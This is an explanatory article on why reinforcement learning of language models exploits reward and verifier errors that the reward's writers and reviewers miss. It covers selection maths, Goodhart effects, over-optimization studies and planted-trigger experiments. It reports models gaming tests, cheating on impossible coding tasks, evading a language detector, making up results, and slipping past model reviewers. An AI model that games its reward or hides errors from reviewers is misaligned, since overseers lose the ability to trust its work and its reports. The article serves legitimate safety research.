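# Why policy optimization finds the reward errors that the reward's writer cannot see

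## Written rewards, their errors and the argument in outline

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. AI developers use it to make language models better at writing code, solving mathematics problems and carrying out long tasks. The score stands in for what the developers want but never matches it exactly. When a model's score rises because of this mismatch, researchers call it reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts rather than improving the intended outcome.

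A lot of reward hacking is crude, and engineers fix it once they see it. Training may also find errors that the reward's writer could look straight at without recognising them as errors, and these are more troubling. The argument for expecting this has several steps, which a small example makes easier to follow.

### A coding policy and its tests

Suppose a company is training a language model to write short programs. This model is the policy, and for any task it gives each possible program some probability of being written. One task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list. Another language model reads the task and writes four unit tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. The list [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [10, 40, 20, 30] should give 30, [5, 4] should give 4, and [-1, -5, -3] should give -3. The reward is 1 if a program passes all four tests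 and 0 otherwise.

The policy writes eight programs. Three fail a test. Four remove repeated numbers, sort the rest and return the second from the top, which is correct. The last one sorts the list without removing repeats and returns the second from the top, so given [7, 7, 3] it returns 7 instead of 3. None of the four tests contains a repeated number, so this program also scores 1. The training algorithm now makes the five passing programs more likely and the three failing ones less likely, and it reinforces the incorrect passing program as strongly as the four correct ones.

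Real training runs look much like this, but on a larger scale. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 programming problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem and scored them with tests that models had helped to write.

Selection can also happen without training. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n programs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which a model also writes the tests and each program's score is the number it passes. The wrong program in the example would also tie for first place under this method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs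 and revising its prompt as three routes to the same failure, in which optimization exploits an evaluator's mistakes.

Optimization pressure is how far training or selection has moved the policy from its starting point. It is usually measured by n in best-of-n selection and often by KL divergence in training. KL divergence grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from the original ones. Some developers penalize KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. Zhang and colleagues set this penalty to zero, partly to encourage the policy to discover boundary cases.

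### Two rewards and two kinds of error

The intended reward is the score a program would get if someone judged it by what the company wants, which here means the right answer on every valid list. The written reward is the score that training uses, here the four tests. Research papers often run the two together. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a program C and a suite of tests with inputs Iᵢ and expected outputs Oᵢ,

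R(C) = 1 if running C on Iᵢ gives Oᵢ for every i, and R(C) = 0 otherwise.

The paper calls the suite in this formula "assumed ideal". An ideal suite, which nobody has, would make the written reward equal the intended reward. According to the paper, a real suite must be sound (the reference solution passes) and discriminative (plausible wrong programs fail).

An unsound test suite produces false negatives, which are correct programs scored as wrong. A suite that discriminates poorly produces false positives, or accepted errors, which are wrong programs scored as right. Two easily confused figures describe how bad the accepted errors are. In the example, the tests accepted one of the policy's four wrong programs, so the false-positive rate is 25 percent. One of the five accepted programs was wrong, so the hacked share is 20 percent. The hacked share can rise during training even if the tests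 don't change, because the policy writes more programs of the kind they wrongly accept.

A policy can exploit a false positive but mostly cannot exploit a false negative. If one test wrongly expected 5 from the list [5, 4], correct programs would fail it and the policy would learn little from that task. But few wrong programs would gain, and the engineers would notice a task that the policy never solves. A false positive gives a wrong program full marks, so training makes programs like it more common, which looks like success on the engineers' charts.

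The division has exceptions. Suppose the model writing the tests overlooks the word "distinct" and adds a fifth test, in which [7, 7, 3] should give 7. The four correct programs now fail and only the wrong one passes, so this one test rewards the mistake and penalises the right answer. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* reports that faulty tests rarely favour faulty programs in practice, but lists inaccurate tests and ambiguous problem statements among the conditions where this does not hold.

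Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence on whether false positives or false negatives matter more. To reduce false positives, they had a model write nearly correct programs, which passed some of the existing tests and failed others, and then write new tests to break them. This increased the number of tests per problem from about 100 to about 200. To reduce false negatives, they added partial credit, so that a correct program that failed one faulty test still earned some reward. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the policy trained with the original tests scored 65.4. The score rose to 67.8 with the new tests alone and to 68.4 when partial credit was added. Most of the gain came from the new tests, but the differences are small and come from only one model.

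### Who writes rewards and who reviews the results

The reward writer is the person or model that produced the written reward. Engineers still write many rewards by hand, such as scripts that compare an answer with a key. Zhang and colleagues regard tests curated by human experts as the most accurate kind, but far too expensive for large training sets. So language models write the tests, programs that generate test inputs, or programs that check whether those inputs obey the rules of the problem. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test-writing model by reinforcement learning, then uses it as the reward source for a coding policy. The policy's pass rate kept rising, whereas it had stalled under an earlier test generator. This is encouraging but weak evidence of better code, because an incorrect program that the tests accept raises the pass rate as much as a correct one.

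Outside programming, the written reward may be a rubric, which lists criteria for a judge model to apply to each answer, or it may be the judge model's own verdict. Someone who forgot to test for repeated numbers may well spot the fault when they read the program. But a judge model that passes a bad essay has already read it, so asking the same model to review the essay again adds little unless the model gets more time, better instructions or new information.

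The reviewer is whoever inspects the trained policy's outputs. This may be the engineer who wrote the reward, a colleague, or, increasingly, another language model. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that model reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating when nobody tells them to look for it, and that a write-up occasionally fools them even when their instructions name the exact type of cheating involved.

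Two wrong programs can both pass the original four tests. One contains a table of the four test inputs with their answers and returns nothing useful for any other list, which any reviewer who opens it will see. The other is the program that does not account for repeated numbers, and it looks like a textbook solution. A reviewer catches its fault only by thinking of repeated numbers, which the test writer failed to do. If the writer would still miss the fault when reading the program, then it belongs to the blind region, the set of outputs that the written reward scores too highly and that its writer would not recognise as wrong when shown them.

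### The argument

1. Every written reward has errors. Two hundred tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, and rubrics and judges have gaps of their own.
2. Training raises the probability of overrated outputs without anyone intending it. The policy needs no wish to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. For the mathematics, see "How selection favours outputs that a reward overrates". The premise needs a qualification too. The policy must sometimes produce the overrated output, and the error must be systematic, that is, tied to some property of the output that the policy can learn to reproduce. See "Which reward errors a policy can reach".
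3. Review removes the exploits that the writer recognises. Engineers find the lookup table, add tests or change the instructions, and train again. See "What review removes and what it leaves".
4. Writer and reviewer share knowledge and habits. Often they are the same person, or two copies of one model. See "How often reward writers and reviewers share mistakes".
5. So the errors that survive lie in the blind region. For direct experimental tests, see "Training runs that made wrong answers more convincing".

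Taken alone, the last step is close to true by definition. If a reviewer looks at everything and removes every fault she recognises, any faults left are ones she did not recognise. The substantive questions are how many faults remain and whether training makes that number grow. The answers depend partly on the generator–verifier gap, the difference between how well a model can judge answers and how well it can produce them ("When checking an answer is easier than producing one"). They also depend on how capable the policy becomes ("When a policy outgrows the writer's judgement") and on whether the reward uses evidence from outside the writer's judgement ("What independent information about correctness can repair").

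Some evidence suggests that the second premise holds. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. But equal reward for right and wrong programs does not by itself explain why training would favour the wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training updates favour hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward, so this happens only in some circumstances.

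The fullest recent statement of the whole argument is *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do safety research and learn from human approval. They argue that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, optimization concentrates the agents' mistakes among those "that human reviewers are least likely to catch". They add that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases, which supports the fourth premise. They also expect agents to make alien mistakes, unlike any a human would make. These mistakes can fall in the blind region because it would never occur to a reviewer that anyone could make them, whereas she may miss other errors because she would have made them herself.

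The same paper concedes that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. Such findings show that reward errors exist and that models exploit them, but because they involve errors that people noticed, they cannot show that the remaining errors are invisible.

### Where the argument comes from

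The first two premises go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who coined the name Goodhart's Curse for a combination of two older ideas. Goodhart's Law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The optimizer's curse, from decision analysis, holds that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to have overestimated it, even if their estimates are right on average. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful optimizer of a proxy will in effect select for places where the proxy exceeds the true value, even if nothing intends this. He also granted that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens. In some simple cases, picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get what one wants.

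The part about review draws most on Paul Christiano's work on how an overseer could reward a capable agent. His informed oversight problem began with an overseer who wants an agent to produce original art but cannot tell from the painting alone whether the agent copied it. jessicat (2016) formalized the problem in *Informed oversight*. Agent A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y), and overseer B gives a reward B(y). Maximizing the reward also maximizes the true value if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict B's errors. This condition can fail even when B is smarter than A, because A may have thoughts while producing y that B never has. For example, if A solves a sudoku and hands over only part of the solution, B may know other solutions to the same puzzle and still be unable to tell whether this part belongs to one.

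In his writing on reward design, Christiano observed that an overseer's first line of defence is to inspect an action before carrying it out, but that this does not stop attacks the overseer cannot recognise. His observation contains the third and fifth premises in outline. His main hopes were that the overseer could be smarter than the agent and could see some of its thinking.

A reader objected that neither hope helps if the attack comes from the training process. The agent might be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation, and training would reinforce that line of thought because it scored well. Another reader replied that the training process is probably much less clever than the agent and changes the agent gradually, so an overseer could inspect successive versions and catch an attack as it developed. The first reader answered that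 even a dumb process might eventually find every attack if it had enough computing power.

The objection seems right about where the pressure comes from. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited when it supplies the training signal. It notes that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's weights. The coding policy that forgets about repeated numbers fits this description. Its reasoning may be an honest attempt at the task, in which case a monitor would find no plot in it. Gradual change gives the overseer many chances to look, but the reader who defended inspection also granted that it fails if training can reach the exploit by steps that all look acceptable to the overseer.

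## How selection favours outputs that a reward overrates

The second premise of the argument, that training makes overrated outputs more likely, rests largely on the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described it for business decisions. Its simplest illustration, reproduced in the reference article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each worth zero. An analyst's estimates of them are unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

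Those options are all worthless, so the winner's whole score is error. When outputs differ in value, a high score comes partly from value and partly from error, and the proportion matters.

### How a high score splits

An output's written reward U is the sum of its true value V (the intended reward) and an error E. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, V with variance 1 and E with variance s². Then s measures how noisy the reward is compared with the differences in true value between outputs.

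For normal variables, the best prediction of E from U is U multiplied by the covariance of E and U and divided by the variance of U. The covariance is s² and the variance is 1 + s², so an output with score U has

expected error = U · s² / (1 + s²) and expected true value = U / (1 + s²).

The score splits in proportion to the two variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this identity and shows that it also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded instead of normal.

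Suppose each output's score is its true value, drawn from a standard normal distribution, plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A policy writes 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. If s = 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. If s = 2, the winner scores about 7.2, but only about 1.4 of that is true value, so the noisier reward selects a worse output despite giving it a much higher score.

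| Outputs to choose from | True value (s = 1) | Error (s = 1) | True value (s = 2) | Error (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

As the premise predicts, the winner's error grows with every row, but so does its true value. In this model, an engineer who selects harder gets a better output than before, though not as good as its score indicates.

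### Why the winner comes from where the writer knows least

The calculation used the same error spread for every output, but a real reward writer judges familiar kinds of output well and unfamiliar kinds badly. Suppose there are 900 familiar outputs with an error spread of 0.5 and 100 unfamiliar ones with a spread of 2, and true value has the same distribution in both groups. The best unfamiliar output then scores about 5.6 on average, compared with 3.6 for the best familiar one, even though the unfamiliar group is a ninth the size. The highest-scoring output overall is an unfamiliar one about 98% of the time.

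That winner has about 1.1 of true value and 4.5 of error. If the engineer had discarded the unfamiliar outputs and chosen among the other 900, she would have got about 2.9 of true value. On average, the unfamiliar outputs are as good as the others, and the reward does not overrate them. But their scores vary more, and selection takes the highest score.

In theory, the reward's writer could correct for this by multiplying each familiar output's score by 0.8 and each unfamiliar one's by 0.2, the shares of true value that the formula gives, and then picking the highest result. But she would need to know which outputs she judges badly, and roughly how badly. A judge model that is confidently wrong about some type of essay has no basis for discounting its scores for those essays.

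Best-of-n selection draws from a fixed mixture of familiar and unfamiliar outputs, but training changes the mixture because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have moved. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two relevant effects. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the table above. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches outputs for which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

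### When more selection stops helping

In the normal model, true value rises without limit as selection gets harder. One might suspect that this depends on value and error being independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If value and error have covariance c, then the expected true value of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is close to

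m · (1 + c) / (1 + s² + 2c).

The proof covers s below 1, but the fraction is an ordinary regression slope, and its sign does not depend on s. The quantity 1 + c is the covariance between score and true value. So if the two are positively correlated among ordinary outputs, more selection keeps improving quality, and if they are negatively correlated, selection reduces quality from the first step. When value and error are jointly normal, quality can't rise for a while and then fall, which is the pattern that worries engineers most.

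When a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting for very high reward can favour outputs with enormous errors and unremarkable true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the effect by treating the reward as the sum of true value and error. If both are normally distributed, extreme values quickly become rare. Of the draws that land at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. A very high reward is therefore most likely to combine a moderately high value with a moderately high error. With heavy tails, it is most likely to combine one enormous term with an unremarkable one.

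Suppose, for example, that true value is normally distributed and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The largest of 1,000 errors will usually be around 10, and the largest of a million around 100, while the largest true value in a million is only about 5. The output with the highest reward is nearly always the one with the largest error, whatever its true value. Choosing the highest-reward output from 10 gives a true value a little above 1 on average. Choosing from 1,000 gives about 0.4, and choosing from a million gives about 0.04, which is almost no better than picking an output at random.

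In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the average of unselected outputs as the threshold rises. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Heavy tails alone produce the weak form when value and error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form, in which large errors occur with low value and selection drives true value to its minimum.

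It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have gained only 0.026 in reward while moving about 13 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, a very small gain for such a large shift. However, their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and future rewards may behave differently.

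If tails are light, the more likely cause of failure is a dependence between value and error that the normal model cannot express. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed and the reward is exact except on mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of average, where it has a large, normally distributed error with mean zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, because only they can be overrated. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but it is actually 1, because the best mediocre outputs need the least error to reach a given score. Either way, selection can stop gaining true value even when the reward is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed.

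### What a KL penalty does, and the pass/fail case

Reinforcement learning shifts probabilities instead of picking one winner. In a common version, the algorithm maximizes the average written reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. If r(y) is the written reward of output y, the best policy for this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short proof. For any policy q, the objective equals β times (log Z minus the KL divergence of q from π). That divergence is never negative and is zero only when q is π, so nothing beats π. A smaller β means more optimization pressure.

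With normal scores, this produces the same split as before. The factor exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(E/β), so the average true value rises by 1/β and the average error by s²/β. The KL divergence is (1 + s²)/(2β²), so both increases grow in proportion to its square root. With heavy-tailed scores, the penalty offers little protection. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can move a small probability, c/t, onto outputs scoring above a very large t. As t grows, the average reward still rises by about c, while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true value hardly changes.

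When scores are graded, training can favour a convincing wrong answer over a plain right one. Suppose a judge model gives a persuasive but wrong essay 0.9 and a sound but dull one 0.7, and the policy starts out writing nine sound essays for every wrong one. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a wrong essay by exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and 45 percent of the essays are wrong. At β = 0.05, the factor is 55 and 86 percent are wrong.

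A pass/fail reward behaves differently because every accepted output has r(y) = 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The eight programs in the coding example give starting probabilities of 50 percent correct, 12.5 percent wrong but passing and 37.5 percent failing. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives 74, 18.5 and 7.5 percent. As β goes to zero, it approaches 80, 20 and 0 percent. This limit is the starting policy restricted to outputs that pass, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Wrong programs that pass become more common, as the premise requires, but the hacked share, meaning the fraction of passing programs that are wrong, stays at 20 percent throughout.

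For a pass/fail reward on a single task, the mathematics of the optimum does not imply that wrong outputs will take over during training just because the reward accepts some of them. Simple versions of the argument overlook this. Wrong outputs will make up a growing share of the accepted outputs on that task only if the scores are graded, for example with partial credit for tests passed, or if something in the way the policy learns favours them.

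The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can rise across many tasks even if it stays the same on each one. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and on these 80 percent of the policy's attempts are correct and no wrong ones pass. On the hard half, 1 percent of attempts are correct, 4 percent are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. At first, under 5 percent of all accepted outputs are wrong. In the filtered model, every attempt passes, but four in five of those on hard tasks are wrong, so 40 percent of all accepted outputs are wrong. The share rises because training raises the pass rate most on the hard tasks, where most passes were already false.

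Real training can also miss the optimum. Without a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues left out when training their coding policy, any mixture of accepted outputs earns the maximum reward, even one wrong program repeated every time. A weak penalty doesn't fully solve this, because a neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in a toy problem with three acceptable outputs. One passes 93 percent of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions, while the other passes 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single output. When β is small, the second scores higher on the objective. The hacked share then jumps if that single output is wrong and falls if it is right. Concentration by itself doesn't favour errors, so the argument needs a reason why learning would settle on the wrong outputs ("Which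 reward errors a policy can reach").

### Measured over-optimization

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned reward before quality falls. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

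The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection, and R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and allowed more optimization before the decline. The researchers interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and a as regressional Goodhart, and the b term mostly as extremal Goodhart. Independent normal noise could explain that gap but not a falling curve.

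One of the experiment's sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which the proxy scored higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. This is only one example, but it shows the main limit of the design. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as truth, so it measures the errors that the proxy makes and the gold model doesn't. Errors that both make, which are the closest thing here to a blind region, count as successes.

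A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, contrary to a common intuition. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes and warned that their laws might not hold for policies able to manipulate the reward deliberately. "When a policy outgrows the writer's judgement" discusses what this implies for much stronger policies.

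Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used summarization tasks, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell, often peaking after a quarter of one pass through the data, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The smallest model over-optimized most, but this doesn't isolate the effect of policy size. In these methods, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so both grow together.

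The 2022 work left one practical question open. More preference data clearly helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the spread of true reward and p the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. In their model, no policy that learns from the comparisons can gain more than

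σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term is the same square-root growth as in the normal model. The other term comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. About 2pM of those responses suit the prompt, so the best anyone can do is find the highest of about 2pM normal draws.

The 2022 laws describe a peak that engineers have to locate for each reward model, whereas the new bound implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, M, and that optimizing beyond this budget brings no further gain. The bound also suggests that adding data helps slowly. Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, but √log M rises by only 40 percent over that range. In their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the peak gold reward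 followed √log M closely, though plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The bound explains why gains run out but not why quality then falls. The experiments also leave the 2022 finding on policy size untested, because they varied the size of the proxies but drew every answer from one fixed policy.

A study from the following month does vary it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies against judge models that compare two stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a judge that answered at once, larger policies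 did better. The early peaks suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't directly contradict the 2022 result, which compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal numbers of steps.

In the same experiments, a judge's average accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward. Reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by the gold model. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2 percent accurate than later in its own training, when it was 82.3 percent accurate. Raychev and colleagues do not establish the cause, but the result is consistent with the 900 and 100 outputs, since accuracy on familiar stories is a weak guide to accuracy on the unusual ones that optimization finds.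 The gold model also has limits, since in one setting a policy it rated highly began 94 percent of its stories with the same line.

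## Which reward errors a policy can reach

The training algorithm works only from the outputs that the policy happens to write and the scores they get. It can therefore reinforce an error only after the policy has made it, and it cannot search the whole reward for its weakest point.

### What training can reinforce

Most of the experiments below use the GRPO algorithm or a close variant. For each task, GRPO samples a group of outputs and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the coding example, five of the eight programs pass, so each passing program, including the wrong one, has an advantage of 0.77 and each failing program has −1.29. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero and the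 task would have no effect on the policy.

Very rare exploits are therefore mostly out of reach. The arithmetic experiments described below sampled up to 128,000 answers in a run. An exploit that the policy wrote once in ten million answers would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a run of that size. But each update changes the policy, and an exploit can become likely enough to be sampled if the intermediate steps toward it also score well.

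How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it is and how well it scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adapts a formula for this from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction f of outputs and has average advantage A, each batch of training raises its log-weight, a number that sets how likely the policy is to produce it, by

κη · f · A,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in one output in 1,000 therefore starts out spreading 200 times more slowly than an equally rewarded one that appears in one in five. The report compares predictions with results across 318 training runs and finds that the two factors together predict better than initial frequency alone.

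A passing output's advantage also shrinks as scores improve, from 2 when a fifth of outputs pass to 0.33 when nine-tenths pass. By then, honest answers already earn nearly the full reward, and an exploit that the policy has not yet learned may never spread. Conversely, an exploit that becomes common early can leave little pressure to learn the task.

### Random errors and the signal factor

Some reward errors have no pattern that a policy could learn to reproduce, however often they occur. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if the chance of a wrong score depends only on whether the answer is right. A verifier that flips a coin before each verdict makes random errors. A systematic error depends on the task and the answer, as when a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word.

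For random errors, a short calculation gives the effect on training. Let FPR be the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. A wrong output earns FPR on average and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

A verifier's J is the probability that it accepts a correct program minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one, so a perfect verifier has a J of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences in reward matter, and random errors multiply the useful signal by J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor, which doesn't change the sign. A test suite that randomly accepted 25 percent of wrong programs and rejected 10 percent of correct ones would have a J of 0.65, and the policy would learn more slowly but in the right direction. At J = 0 it would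 learn nothing, and below zero it would learn to write wrong programs.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, finds that this theory holds up fairly well. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards on 40 percent of questions were flipped, which gives a J of only 0.2. With clean rewards it reached 76 percent. But the theory fails in some cases. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4. Rad and colleagues found that, of two verifiers with a J of 0.3 on a coding task, the one with more false positives produced a worse policy.

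In the earlier selection tables, each output had a fixed error, so an output with a lucky error kept its high score every time. The random errors here change with each verdict, so a lucky output gets an ordinary score next time and the errors average out over training. Test suites are closer to having fixed errors, since an incorrect program that passes four tests will pass them on every attempt.

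### Triggers planted in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to a perfect verifier for a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models (models without instruction training) for up to 500 steps, sampling four answers to each of 64 problems at every step. Before training, about 20 percent of the models' answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model answered correctly on one attempt.

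| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
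| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did modest damage. The systematic false negative also did modest damage, because the policy learned to avoid the format that lost it reward. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic, while OLMo learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words.

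Systematic false positives were much worse, and two that seem equally silly had very different results. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned full marks, the policy stopped improving at a mediocre level. In a separate run that gave full marks to any answer containing "python", the policy lost the ability to do the task.

This happened because each policy moved towards the kind of answer in which the rewarded word already occurred, rather than inserting the word into its usual answer. Answers that opened with "Certainly!" usually worked through the sum properly, so rewarding that word left the arithmetic mostly intact. The model could not run code, so answers containing "python" usually contained code followed by a made-up result. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced making up results. For the problem above, one of these answers gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

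To measure this, the researchers defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They scored a sample of answers with the perfect verifier, computed each answer's advantage from those true scores and averaged the advantages of the answers containing the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

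| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Rewarding a common phrase that appeared in bad answers caused collapse. The phrase, "reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rewarding a rarer phrase that appeared in equally bad answers did no harm. Correct answers were more common than that phrase at the start and probably spread faster, until the average reward was so high that the phrase added little. Rewarded phrases that appeared in good answers spread whether they were common or rare, because learning the task also made them more frequent. Training then stalled in these cases because nearly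 every answer received full reward, whether or not it was correct.

Other results fit this account. When the "python" run was repeated with an instruction-trained model, the model never wrote the word and learned as if the verifier were perfect. The base models did not exploit the error when the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time. In that case, a wrong answer with the word received an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer received 1.

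The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the policy. With a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low, training plateaued. Accepting errors in only one direction lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final policy worse, probably because training now favored consistent errors in that direction.

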